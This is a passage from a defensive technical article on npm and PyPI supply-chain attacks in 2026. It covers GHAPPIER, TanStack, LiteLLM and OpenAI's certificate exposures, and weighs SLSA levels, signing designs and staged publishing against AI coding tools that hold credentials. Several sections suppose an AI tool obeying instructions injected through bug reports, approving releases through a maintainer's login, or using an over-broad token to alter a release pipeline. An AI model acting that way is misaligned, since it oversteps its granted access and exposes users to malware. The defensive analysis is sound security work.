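In September 2026, an attacker obtained valid provenance without breaking any of the isolation rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports findings by the security company CloudSEK about @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, a package that runs an MCP server. The attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September. CloudSEK couldn't establish how the attacker got access but suspects malware on a developer's machine.

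The account could already push to the main branch. The attacker changed three lines of the release workflow so any push to that branch would start it. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so it could publish without human involvement. Their first release was broken, but the next one contained GHAPPIER, a program that downloads more malicious code and eventually gives the attacker remote control of the machine. npm listed this version as the latest for about 36 minutes.

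GHAPPIER was a single line in a 99 KB file. It ran when someone started the server, not when they installed the package, so npm 12's limits on install scripts would not have stopped it. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation.

The provenance record for this release was valid, and it correctly named the attacker's commit. npm's command for checking signatures would have accepted the package. CloudSEK found no exploited flaw in GitHub or npm, because the attacker used only permissions the maintainer's account already had.

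| | TanStack | GHAPPIER |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malicious code came from | A poisoned cache | A commit on the main branch |
| Whether the named source contained it | No | Yes |
| What the attacker controlled | Code running in the release job | An account with push access |
| Effect of Level 3 isolation | Would have blocked the cache route | None, since the platform built what it was given |

GHAPPIER is part of a wider pattern. Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) describes an attack in July that began much like the one on TanStack, with a workflow that ran an outsider's pull request. But this attacker stole a bot's access token and used it to push commits to branches that triggered automatic publishing. The project's normal release workflows then built packages with valid provenance from those commits.

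In August, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a widely used data-caching library, and pushed malicious code to its main branch. The resulting releases again had valid provenance. According to an SC Media opinion column, *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, the malware spread within hours to more than 1,280 packages, using credentials it had stolen from build machines.

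If an AI coding tool with push access committed a harmful change to a branch that publishes automatically, the provenance record would accurately identify that commit. Build provenance therefore gives little protection against a harmful edit unless someone also checks how the edit entered the source.

### Recording how the source changed

SLSA has covered that earlier stage since November 2025, when SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of the specification with a new Source Track. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

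1. The project uses version control, which gives each version of the source a fixed identity.
2. The code host preserves the branch's history and records who changed it, when, and under which rules.
3. The code host enforces the organisation's own rules on chosen branches.
4. At least two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches.

Level 4 would have made the GHAPPIER attack much harder, because the stolen account could not have changed the main branch on its own. The rule also applies to the workflow file, since that file is part of the source. If reviewers ask for edits, they must also review the final version, which closes one of the approval gaps described earlier.

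An attacker with an administrator's account could try to turn the review rule off. Under SLSA's continuity requirement, a project can claim a rule only from when it began enforcing it, and must start again after any gap. A consumer who insists on Level 4 should therefore reject a version added while the rule was off. This works only if the consumer checks the source records as well as the build provenance. The SLSA maintainers suggest a policy program that requires both before it accepts a package.

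Level 4 would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because nobody merged the malicious code into the main branch. Even when code is merged, an accomplice could supply the second approval, or two honest reviewers could miss the same back door.

Projects with a single maintainer can't reach Level 4, but they could still set up an alert for changes to the events that start a release workflow, as CloudSEK recommends. In the GHAPPIER case, that change came 14 minutes before the workflow could publish. The alert would have had to go somewhere the maintainer's account didn't control, or the attacker could have deleted it. Consumers can do a similar check by finding the commit in the provenance record and comparing its workflow file with the one from the previous release.

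Most changes to workflow files are legitimate, so a person has to judge these alerts. The alerts can also miss changes to other files a workflow uses, as in Hossen's study.

### What an independent rebuild can compare

A rebuilder is an independent party that builds a package again from the published source, on its own machines. If the build is reproducible, the same source, tools and instructions produce the same file, down to the last byte. The rebuilder can then compare hashes:

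hash(published package) = hash(rebuilt package)

If the hashes match, the published package is what this source produces. If they don't, someone may have tampered with the original build, or the build tools may have inserted the current time, listed files in a different order or used a newer version of a dependency. A mismatch is a useful warning only after the project has removed such harmless variation. A build step that uses a language model to write code would be especially hard to reproduce, because the model may produce different code each time.

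A clean rebuild would have exposed the TanStack attack. The rebuilder's machines would not have shared TanStack's poisoned cache, so the rebuilt packages would have lacked the malware. Users can also install packages directly from a rebuilder they trust. The SLSA maintainers recommend this as protection against a compromised original pipeline, but users then depend on the rebuilder's security instead.

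Rebuilding would not have exposed GHAPPIER. The malicious line was in the source listed in the provenance record, so an independent build would have included it too, and the hashes could have matched. Rebuilding would also fail to expose a malicious dependency like those in the PromptMink campaign if both builds downloaded the same version.

What a rebuild can detect also depends on the source used. In the XZ Utils case, a rebuild from the release archive would have reproduced the back door. Comparing the archive with the public repository could have revealed the extra script, although release archives often contain legitimate generated files that the repository lacks.

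### Records of AI authorship

The build record described above identifies a commit but not who or what wrote the code in it. To find out whether an AI tool wrote or approved a change, a consumer has to check the source history, which may contain several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| An author or co-author line naming a model | Whoever made the commit | Very little, since people can enter any name |
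| GitHub's "Verified" mark on a Copilot commit | GitHub | Copilot made the commit and nobody has altered it |
| The contributor named in a source provenance record | The code host | Which account the host associated with the change |
| A project's own label in a source summary | The code host and the project | The host enforced a rule that the project had defined |

The TanStack attack shows that an author line is weak evidence of who wrote a commit. The attacker gave the malicious commit an author called "claude", with an address made to look like a GitHub account. TanStack found that this identity had no connection to Anthropic's model. The malware also used the address when it saved stolen data to GitHub, according to The Hacker News. An investigator who relied on author names would have wrongly attributed a person's attack to an AI tool.

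A voluntary disclosure has the same weakness even when it is true. The SLSA maintainers' article about TanStack ends with a note that they wrote it with Claude's help. Readers have only the maintainers' word for this, just as they have only a programmer's word when he or she adds a model's name to a commit.

GitHub's signature on Copilot's work is stronger evidence, because an outsider can't produce it just by typing a name. But it covers only commits that the tool makes under its own identity. If a developer copies code from an AI tool and commits it personally, GitHub records the developer as the author, so a missing AI label is not evidence that a person wrote the code.

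The Source Track lets projects add their own labels. A project could define one to mean that a person had reviewed every change from its AI tool's account. The code host would vouch that it had enforced the rule, and the project would have to explain what the rule meant. The label could still miss AI-written code submitted through a developer's account.

SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human, so an AI reviewer can't supply one of the two approvals that Level 4 requires. This matters now that GitHub lets projects count Copilot's approval towards their own requirements. If an AI tool submits a change under its own account, Level 4 requires two human reviewers, because the tool doesn't count as a trusted author either.

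As an exception, SLSA lets an organisation allow "trusted robots" to merge changes without review by two people. Its example is Dependabot, GitHub's program for updating dependencies. A trusted robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and no single party may be able to influence its identity or code.

It isn't clear whether an AI coding tool could qualify. Its program may be well protected, but its behaviour also depends on text that strangers may have written. SLSA's definition covers the robot's code and doesn't mention its instructions. An organisation could therefore argue that its AI tool fits the definition, even if text in a bug report could change what the tool does. If the organisation granted the exception, a consumer who looked only at the source level might not realise that the tool had merged a change without human review.

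## Which credentials should the tool be able to reach?

An AI coding tool doesn't need credentials for signing or uploading packages to fix the date library's leap-year bug, but it may be able to reach them if it runs inside a release job, can push to the repository or works on a maintainer's laptop. The harm it could do in each case depends on how the project authorises its releases.

### Four ways to authorise a release

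The simplest design is a stored publish token, which works from any machine until it expires or someone revokes it. Build runners often hold such tokens, which is how the keyv worm spread, according to SC Media. npm used to issue "classic" tokens that could last indefinitely and covered many packages. It revoked them all in December 2025, according to The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026). Maintainers who publish by hand now log in for a session of about two hours, and by default they need a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code. As of February 2026, they could still create 90-day tokens that skipped the second proof, although SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* had reported plans for a seven-day limit. In July, GitHub announced that it was phasing out the exemption from the second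 proof.

With trusted publishing, the project has no long-lived secret to lose, and the publishing credential that npm issues to the job expires within minutes. But code running in that job can still use the credential, as the attacker's code did at TanStack.

A separate signing service keeps the signing key on a machine that runs none of the project's code. A job sends the service a package's hash to sign. Before signing, the service applies its own rules, such as accepting only packages built from a protected branch or waiting for a person to confirm. The job can't copy the key, and the service can log every request. But the service can't determine from a hash whether the package is harmful, and its signature protects only users whose software checks for it.

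In threshold signing, several people or machines each hold one key, and the user's software accepts a release only if enough of them have signed it.

| Design | Tool runs code in the release job | Tool can push to the repository | Tool runs on a maintainer's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored publish token | Can copy the token and publish from anywhere | Can add a workflow that reads the token, unless the project restricts which branches may use it | Can copy any token saved there |
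| Trusted publishing | Can publish while the job runs | Can often publish by adding or changing a workflow | Finds no publish token, but can push code or use a logged-in npm account |
| Separate signing service | Can request a signature but not copy the key | Can change what the service receives, and its rules if they are in the repository | Can approve a request if the laptop alone is enough to do so |
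| Threshold of two keys out of three | Gets one signature at most, if the job holds one key | Gets no key, but may mislead the people who sign | Gets one signature, if the laptop holds one key |

The laptop is a problem for all four designs because anyone using a maintainer's account can usually change the publishing rules. Someone logged in to npm as the maintainer may be able to create a new token or configure npm to trust a different workflow. A second proof of identity helps, but the attackers who compromised the popular package chalk in 2025 tricked its maintainer into giving them both the password and the one-time code, according to The Hacker News.

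### How npm matches a token to a job

To set up trusted publishing for the date library, the maintainer tells npm which job may publish it. For a project on GitHub, GitHub lists four values: the user or organisation, the repository, the workflow's file name and the environment name. An environment is a named set of rules and secrets. A project can limit it to certain branches, or require a person's approval before a job may use it.

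When the release job sends npm its OIDC token, npm compares the details in the token with the values the maintainer entered. It issues the publishing credential only if they match.

The environment is optional, and without it the match doesn't restrict which branch the workflow runs from. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, describes an attack on Red Hat's npm packages on 1 June 2026. The attacker had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to push short-lived branches, each containing a counterfeit release workflow with the file name npm expected. Because npm accepted that name on any branch, the attacker was able to publish more than 30 packages, by BoostSecurity's count, without touching the protection on the main branch.

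*The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, a post on the personal blog Arrange Act Assert, explains why the workflow file's name is a poor check. Workflow files are part of the repository, so anyone who can push a branch can create one with any name. The OIDC token records which branch the job ran on, but by default npm doesn't require a particular branch.

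A maintainer can close this gap by naming an environment in npm's settings and limiting that environment to the main branch on GitHub. A job on a throwaway branch then can't use the environment, so its token won't match npm's settings. The branch limit wouldn't have stopped the GHAPPIER attacker, who pushed directly to the main branch. In that case, according to Infosecurity Magazine, "push access was publish access". To stop that attack, the environment would also have had to require an approval that the stolen account couldn't give.

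For an AI coding tool, permission to push a branch can amount to permission to publish. Workflows on the branch of GitHub's own cloud agent normally wait for a person's approval, but a tool that uses a developer's GitHub login may have no such restriction. For some types of token, GitHub treats editing workflow files as a separate permission, so a project can give the tool a token without that permission.

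### When a name changes hands

Bloom Security found a flaw in how npm's trusted publishing checked a repository's identity. The OIDC token includes the repository's permanent ID number, but npm checked only the name, at least until the repository had published a version of the package.

Suppose the date library's maintainer set up trusted publishing for example/date-library but kept using an old token to publish. A year later, the maintainer renamed the repository and forgot about the npm setting. If someone else could then claim the old name, they could create a repository under it and add a workflow with the expected name. GitHub would correctly report the new repository's name and ID, and npm would accept the name.

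The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) quotes Bloom as saying the flaw applies only if the repository has never published the package to npm. That makes the flaw narrower than Help Net Security's account suggests, since projects already publishing from their repository should have been safe. Bloom still counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. GitHub retires some heavily used names when their owner leaves, but Bloom says its count includes only names an attacker could claim.

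Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after 8 July, despite six further messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced that a new configuration would expire after 48 hours unless the project used it to publish successfully. The first successful publication ties the configuration to the repository's permanent ID, so npm relies on the name for two days at most, instead of indefinitely. In its statement to Help Net Security, GitHub didn't say whether it also tied older configurations to an ID. Maintainers can run `npm trust list` to check their configurations, then delete and recreate any that point to a renamed or transferred repository. Bloom says npm's arrangement with GitLab has the same weakness.

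Tokens used to log in to cloud services already had a similar problem, because the new owner of a recycled name could obtain a token that looked like the old owner's. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that it would prevent this by including permanent IDs in the tokens. Repositories created after 18 June use the new format automatically. Older ones have to opt in, according to BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats*. A project that lets its release job use a signing key in a cloud service should therefore check which format its tokens use.

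npm's October update also rejects OIDC tokens from jobs that start when someone comments on an issue. It had already blocked `pull_request_target`, the trigger that ran the outsider's code in the TanStack attack. Strangers can set off both triggers, so neither should lead directly to a release. The Hacker News doesn't mention a similar block for jobs that start when someone opens an issue, as Cline's issue-sorting job did.

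### One unrevoked key at LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software use many AI models through one interface. The security company Socket puts its downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Attackers compromised its releases twice in 2026, and the defences added after the first attack didn't stop the second.

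In March, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* traces the theft of a stored publish token to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's pipeline. Attackers had altered Trivy five days earlier, and it could steal the token because it had access to it in the pipeline.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. Dholakia and Jaffer's *April townhall updates* describes separate environments for different stages, so that one compromised step wouldn't have access to everything. The company also adopted trusted publishing and signed its container images (packaged copies of the program ready to run on a server). According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish.

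The second attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when an engineer committed a settings file to a public repository. The file contained the master key for a system LiteLLM used to run AI coding agents. The team noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the key for revocation. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), which quotes the company's own investigation, reports that nobody revoked it.

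On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found the GitHub token that the agents used to open pull requests. Opening pull requests needs access to a few repositories at most, but this token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Nobody had limited its permissions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.

The attacker stole two engineers' GitHub tokens by pushing throwaway branches with workflows that sent the tokens out, then deleted the records of those runs. On 21 October, the attacker overrode LiteLLM's branch protection and changed the release pipeline to take its source from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the genuine BerriAI/litellm. The pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0, which contained malware.

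The release still needed approval, which normally came from the account tied to the office laptop. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to allow more frequent releases, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

PyPI removed the poisoned LiteLLM version after less than two hours. By then it had about 49,000 downloads, according to figures from the security company Wiz in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The malware stole credentials whenever Python started, even if the user never ran LiteLLM.

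Early reports blamed Claude Code for exposing the tokens in LiteLLM's logs. LiteLLM had suspected this during its investigation, but it replaced that account on 23 October and now blames the unrevoked key, without accusing an AI tool of acting on its own. The incident still holds a lesson for AI tools, because an agent that followed an injected instruction, or took an unauthorised action of its own, could have used the token LiteLLM gave it to change the release pipeline.

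A token limited to pull requests in one repository would have given the attacker much less access, even with the master key still valid. The token should also belong to an account used only by the agents, so that its permissions don't grow with a person's job and the project can revoke it without locking anyone out. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) explains that, since August, administrators have been able to revoke every token of one type during an incident. This could have helped with the stolen GitHub tokens, but not with the leaked master key, which belonged to a different system.

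LiteLLM has since replaced its stored image-signing key and then moved to signing without a stored key, according to the company's incident reports. That removes a key someone could steal, but it would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that was allowed to use the key and didn't need to copy it.

### OpenAI's signing certificates

A job that downloads software while it has access to a signing key can expose the key, even if nobody changes the job's workflow. OpenAI confirmed in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that this happened at the company on 31 March 2026. Attackers had published a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, and an OpenAI workflow that signed the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran it.

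The workflow had access to the signing certificate for several applications, including the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It also had the credentials for notarisation, in which Apple checks an application and records its approval. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't stolen the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the job. OpenAI found no misuse but replaced the certificate anyway.

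OpenAI traced the problem to a workflow setting. The workflow identified an outside component by a tag, which the component's owner could move to a different version, instead of by a fixed commit hash. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it could install a package within minutes of its release.

Notarisation gave OpenAI some protection while it replaced the certificate. OpenAI blocked new notarisations that used the old certificate, so Macs would by default reject a fake application signed with it. Apple was in effect a separate service with its own rules. That protection might have failed if an attacker had taken both the signing and notarisation credentials before anyone noticed. The signing job had access to both.

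Six weeks later, malware from the TanStack attack infected two OpenAI employees' devices and put signing certificates at risk again. The attacker used the employees' access to enter some of the company's source repositories. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), those repositories contained signing certificates for its products. The company had begun adding a minimum age for packages after the Axios incident, but the two devices didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI again found no misuse and replaced the certificates, so Mac users had to update their OpenAI applications a second time.

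If a certificate and its private key are stored in a repository, any program with even read-only access to that repository can copy the key. This includes an AI coding tool asked to fix an unrelated bug.

### A safer arrangement of jobs

A project can avoid most of these exposures by splitting its work into three jobs with different credentials. For the date library, they could work like this:

1. **The editing job.** The AI tool reads the bug report, changes the code and runs the tests. It has no signing key or publish token and no permission to request an OIDC token. It can push only to its own branch, and later jobs never reuse its files. A person reviews and merges the change.
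2. **The build job.** A fresh runner fetches the exact commit that the reviewer approved. It downloads the dependencies at fixed versions, ignores shared caches and builds the package. It has no signing or publishing credentials either, because build scripts and dependencies can run any code they contain.
3. **The signing job.** Another fresh runner receives the finished package as a file. It checks that the hash matches the build job's output, that the build succeeded and that the commit has the required approvals. Then it signs the package and uploads it. It doesn't run the AI tool, install dependencies or execute anything inside the package.

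The last rule requires some care. npm can run a project's own scripts when it publishes from the project's folder, so the signing job should upload a finished archive instead. The project should pin any outside component the job uses to a specific commit hash, as OpenAI's case showed. Only this job should have permission to request an OIDC token, and the project should limit the job's environment to the main branch.

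In the TanStack case, the build job would have ignored the poisoned cache, and even if the malware had got in some other way, it would have had no permission to publish. In the Axios case, the malware would have run in the build job, away from the signing certificate.

Separating signing from the build can't stop a malicious dependency from changing the package during the build. The signing job would receive the altered package with a matching hash and sign it. The attacker wouldn't get the signing key, which limits the damage to that release, but users would still receive the malware.

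The arrangement also fails if the tool can change it. LiteLLM had separate environments, but the attacker's token could override the rules that kept them apart. So the tool's account shouldn't have administrator rights, and someone outside the release team should own the files that define these jobs. For a project with valuable releases, it makes sense to keep the signing rules in a separate system with a different login, so that a repository owner's token isn't enough to change them.

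Using three separate jobs may be inconvenient for a small project, because building without a cache takes longer and passing a package between jobs adds steps that can break. But a maintainer can set up the jobs once and reuse them, while reviewing every line an AI tool writes takes time with each change. A project that can manage only one part of this setup should keep publishing credentials out of any job that runs the tool.

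### Separate names for test and production versions

Cline's nightly tokens could publish production versions because nightly and production releases shared a publisher identity and a package name. Trusted publishing doesn't solve this by itself. Since September 2026, an npm package can have several trusted publishing configurations, so a project can use one workflow for stable versions and another for test versions. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) describes these configurations as additive, so each one is another way to get an upload accepted. They set conditions on the repository, workflow and environment, but GitHub mentions none on the version number. Someone who controlled the nightly workflow might therefore be able to publish what looked like a stable release.

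If nightly builds have a separate package name, such as date-library-nightly, npm can allow the nightly workflow to publish that package but not date-library. The project could then use an AI tool in the nightly release without giving it a way to reach most users. If the project must use one name, it can restrict the nightly workflow to submitting versions for a person's approval, an option that the Japanese technology site @IT (2026) describes.

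Separate package names help only if each has its own credentials, because a token that covers all of a maintainer's packages covers both names. The project also has to register the test name before an impostor does, and testers have to ask for it explicitly. Testers are still exposed if the nightly workflow is compromised, so the project should state on the test package's page that it has weaker protection.

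### Requiring more than one key

All of these measures are meant to prevent the theft or misuse of a key. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and colleagues (2010) instead assumed that attackers would eventually obtain some keys. Their design, The Update Framework, limits what an attacker can do with those keys.

The framework gives different keys different jobs, which it calls roles. In its current form, the main ones are:

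- **Root** lists which keys are valid for every role, and can replace them.
- **Targets** lists the files that users may install, with their hashes.
- **Snapshot** records which versions of those lists belong together.
- **Timestamp** confirms, often daily or more frequently, which snapshot is the latest.

The timestamp key has to be online because it signs so often, which makes it easier to steal. But a thief with only that key can't add a malicious file. At worst, they can keep users on an old version for a while. The root keys can stay offline because people rarely need them. Every signed list also has an expiry date, so a forgotten one stops working on its own. LiteLLM's master key, by contrast, still worked more than four months after the leak.

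Each role can also require a threshold of signatures. The user's software counts valid signatures from different keys and rejects the list if there are too few. Suppose a project has three keys, and an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each one independently. If p is that chance, the probability that the attacker gets at least two is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028

This is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a project that relies on a single key.

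| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can sign | Keys the project can lose and still release |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 2 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 1 |
| All three | 0.1% | 0 |

Many open-source projects match the top row, because each maintainer can publish alone. Adding a maintainer then makes a theft more likely to succeed. Requiring all three signatures is safest against theft, but one lost key or one maintainer on holiday would block a security fix.

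The benefit depends on the keys being independent. If one AI tool can reach two of the three keys, and an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over that tool, the risk goes back to 10%. LiteLLM's rule that two engineers must take part in a release failed because one attacker had both engineers' tokens.

Keys on different laptops may be less independent than they look if every maintainer uses the same AI coding tool. A malicious update to the tool, like the one to Cline in February, could reach all of them at once. If there were a 5% chance of such an update exposing all three keys, the overall risk would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7%, and most of the benefit of having three people hold the keys would be gone.

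Maintainers can reduce this risk by keeping their keys on hardware devices that sign only when someone touches them. An AI tool can't touch the device, but it could change the file that the maintainer is about to sign. A maintainer who signs whatever hash the laptop shows adds little protection, so at least one signer should get the hash from a separate build on a machine the tool can't reach.

A signature threshold is harder to enforce when publishing through npm or PyPI, because their standard installers don't check how many maintainers signed a package. A project can require two signatures in its own signing service before uploading, but an attacker who took over that service could bypass the requirement. Users get the full benefit only if their own software checks the signatures.

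## What can stop a bad release after upload?

A registry can still hold back a bad version after the release job has uploaded it, and users' software can refuse to install it for a few days. If both fail, someone has to notice the version and withdraw it. The harm depends largely on how many machines install it before then.

### npm's approval queue

In May 2026, GitHub, which runs npm, made staged publishing generally available. An uploaded version goes into a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that approval takes a two-factor check, meaning a second proof of identity. For the date library, a staged release would work like this:

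1. The signing job uploads the finished package to the queue. This step needs no two-factor check, so the job can run with nobody present.
2. npm scans the package for malware. Since September, maintainers can't approve a version on npm's website until the scan has finished, according to GitHub.
3. A maintainer inspects the version on the website or downloads it.
4. The maintainer approves or rejects it, and npm asks for the second proof either way.

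A hijacked release job can't approve its own upload. According to npm's command reference, the short-lived credential a job gets through trusted publishing can add a version to the queue but can't release it.

The queue helps only if the project also blocks ways to publish without it. Maintainers can still publish directly while other versions wait. According to the same reference, staged publishing doesn't in itself make an account more secure, and maintainers should also block direct publishing from their workflows, forbid publishing with tokens and delete any token that skips the two-factor check. In September, GitHub made staging the default for trusted publishing, so a project now has to opt in to direct publishing for each configuration. A single configuration that allows direct publishing can undo the protection, because any matching configuration is enough.

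GitHub is also retiring the tokens that skip the check. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (31 July 2026), these tokens can no longer create other tokens, change a package's maintainers or alter its trusted publishing settings. They can still publish directly, but GitHub aims to end that in January 2027. After that, they will only be able to read private packages and add versions to the queue. If Cline's surviving token was of this kind, that limit would have prevented the intruder from releasing version 2.3.0 with it alone.

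### What PyPI and Apple offer

PyPI has no approval queue. *PEP 694* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022) proposed a way to upload all of a release's files to a private stage, test them and then publish them together. It was still a draft at the end of November 2026. The stage is meant for testing. Unless the registry added a stricter rule, any account or job with permission to upload could also publish the staged files, so someone with a stolen upload token could still complete a release alone.

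Since July, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old. One version of a Python package can consist of several files for different systems, and projects used to be able to add files years later. A thief could have added a poisoned file to an old version that people already trusted. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known attack of this kind. It also found that the change would affect few projects, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

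Apple's notarisation, which gave OpenAI some protection after the Axios attack, is an automated check with no approval step for the developer. Its main advantage is that Apple can later revoke its approval, and Macs will then refuse to open copies that users already have. npm and PyPI cannot block packages that are already installed.

| | npm | PyPI | Apple's notarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before users can install | Malware scan, usually about five minutes | Checks on file format and age of release | Automated malware check |
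| Maintainer's approval after upload | Optional, with a two-factor check | None | None |
| After someone finds malware | Removes the version | Can quarantine the whole project | Can block installed copies |

### What the approval stops

npm launched staged publishing 11 days after the TanStack attack, in which malware used the release job's own identity to upload 84 versions. Had TanStack been able to limit that job to staging, all 84 would have waited in the queue for a maintainer.

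An npm setting that limits a job to staging would also have hindered the GHAPPIER attacker. The attacker rewrote the release workflow, but the setting is stored on npm, so nobody can change it by pushing to the repository. The protection might have failed if the attacker could also reach the maintainer's npm login.

InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* reports that Khan, who found the flaw at Cline, urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn on staged publishing immediately. One programmer called the feature a band-aid, and another pointed out that it helps only if maintainers use it. The second objection seems more serious, because staged publishing doesn't protect users when the packages they depend on bypass it.

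Approval also fails if the maintainer doesn't inspect the staged packages. At TanStack, a maintainer had merged a routine fix five minutes before the malware's first upload and would have expected new versions at about that time. The staged packages would have had the right names and valid provenance. npm is also introducing batch approval. According to npm's guide, one two-factor check can release up to 100 versions, as long as each belongs to a different package. A busy maintainer could have used it to release all 84 malicious versions with two checks.

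### When the AI tool shares the maintainer's laptop

An AI coding tool on a maintainer's laptop may be able to use the maintainer's npm login. The login alone won't release a staged version, but npm lets maintainers approve one from the command line and include a one-time code in the command. If a program on the same laptop generates those codes and the tool can read them, the tool could approve a release by itself, and npm would record the approval as the maintainer's.

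Passkeys make it harder for a tool to approve a release without the maintainer. A passkey is a secret key held by a device, which normally uses it only after a touch, fingerprint or PIN. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that npm would phase out one-time codes in favour of passkeys. A tool can't supply a fingerprint, but it could start an approval when the maintainer expects a prompt for something else. If the prompt doesn't name the package, the maintainer may confirm the wrong action.

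GitHub recommends that maintainers use "a trusted device" to approve releases. For a project that uses AI coding tools, this should mean a phone or second computer that runs none of them. Attackers may still try to take over that device. Willison passes on a warning from September that attackers were inviting prominent Rust programmers to video calls and persuading them to install malware. The same trick had led to a compromised Rust package the month before.

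### What the approver should see

npm shows the approver the package's name, version, publisher and hash, along with the tag that tells installers which version to fetch by default. These details help with an upload that nobody expected, but a poisoned version of an expected release can look correct in every one of them. The approver also needs to know what is inside the package. npm lets them download the contents, but its guide describes no automatic comparison with anything else.

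It would be especially useful to compare the package with both the previous version and a clean build of the tagged source, which is the commit the project has labelled with this version number. The two comparisons reveal different problems, as some of the year's bad releases show.

| Release | Compared with the tagged source | Compared with the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, March 2026 | No matching release on GitHub | A new dependency that someone had only just published |
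| TanStack, May 2026 | Malicious code missing from the source | The same code, with no fix to explain it |
| GHAPPIER, September 2026 | No difference | One malicious line in a 99 KB file |

The details for Axios come from Willison, who noticed that the malicious LiteLLM versions published in March also had no matching GitHub release. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* also treats LiteLLM as a case where the package didn't match its source.

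Checking a package's contents also catches honest mistakes. In late March 2026, a routine update put the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into a public package. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) attributes this to a packaging error. Within hours, developers had copied roughly 512,000 lines. Withdrawing the package could not remove those copies, so only a check before release would have kept the code private.

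Checking the package against a list of allowed files, and blocking the release if it contained anything else, would have caught this mistake. Comparing it with the previous version would also have worked, provided that version didn't have the same fault. A scan for foreign code would have missed the unwanted files because they were Anthropic's own source.

For the leap-year fix, an approver could then see a short report such as this:

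- the package matches a clean build of commit 4b1e…07;
- four lines in one file differ from the previous version;
- there are no new files, dependencies or install scripts;
- the tests passed and two named people approved the commit.

A maintainer can read the report in a few seconds and open the four lines. If it listed 200 new files for a leap-year fix, even a hurried approver would probably stop.

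A program outside the release job should produce the report, since malware inside the job could falsify it. An AI tool's description of its own release can't replace that report. Google's OSS Rebuild, which rebuilds popular packages, already makes such comparisons and ignores harmless differences like archive compression, according to Willison. It works on packages that are already public, so a software project would have to run its own comparison while a version is still in the queue.

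### Scanning every upload

In July 2026, npm began introducing malware scans that run before a new version can be installed. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) gives a typical delay of five minutes, or 15 minutes or more at busy times. npm then publishes the version, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. A publisher whose version is blocked may be able to appeal. The scan covers every package, including those that don't use staged publishing.

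GitHub hasn't said how much malware the scan catches. In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the change but points out that the announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate. It quotes a GitHub engineer who wrote in April that npm already scanned every version after publication, with a person confirming each detection. The engineer explained that wrongly flagging even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware argues that nobody could review so many cases in five minutes, so npm must now be blocking some packages automatically. It also assumes that npm still uses the same scanner, which GitHub hasn't confirmed.

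OpenSourceMalware expects the scan to stop crude and familiar malware but miss code that waits before acting or arrives in a later update. Two cases since July give some support to this. GHAPPIER was the latest version of its package for about 36 minutes in September. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that recorded millions of downloads before npm removed it. Neither relied on install scripts. These cases aren't enough to calculate a miss rate, because nobody outside GitHub knows how many packages the scan has blocked.

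### Waiting a few days

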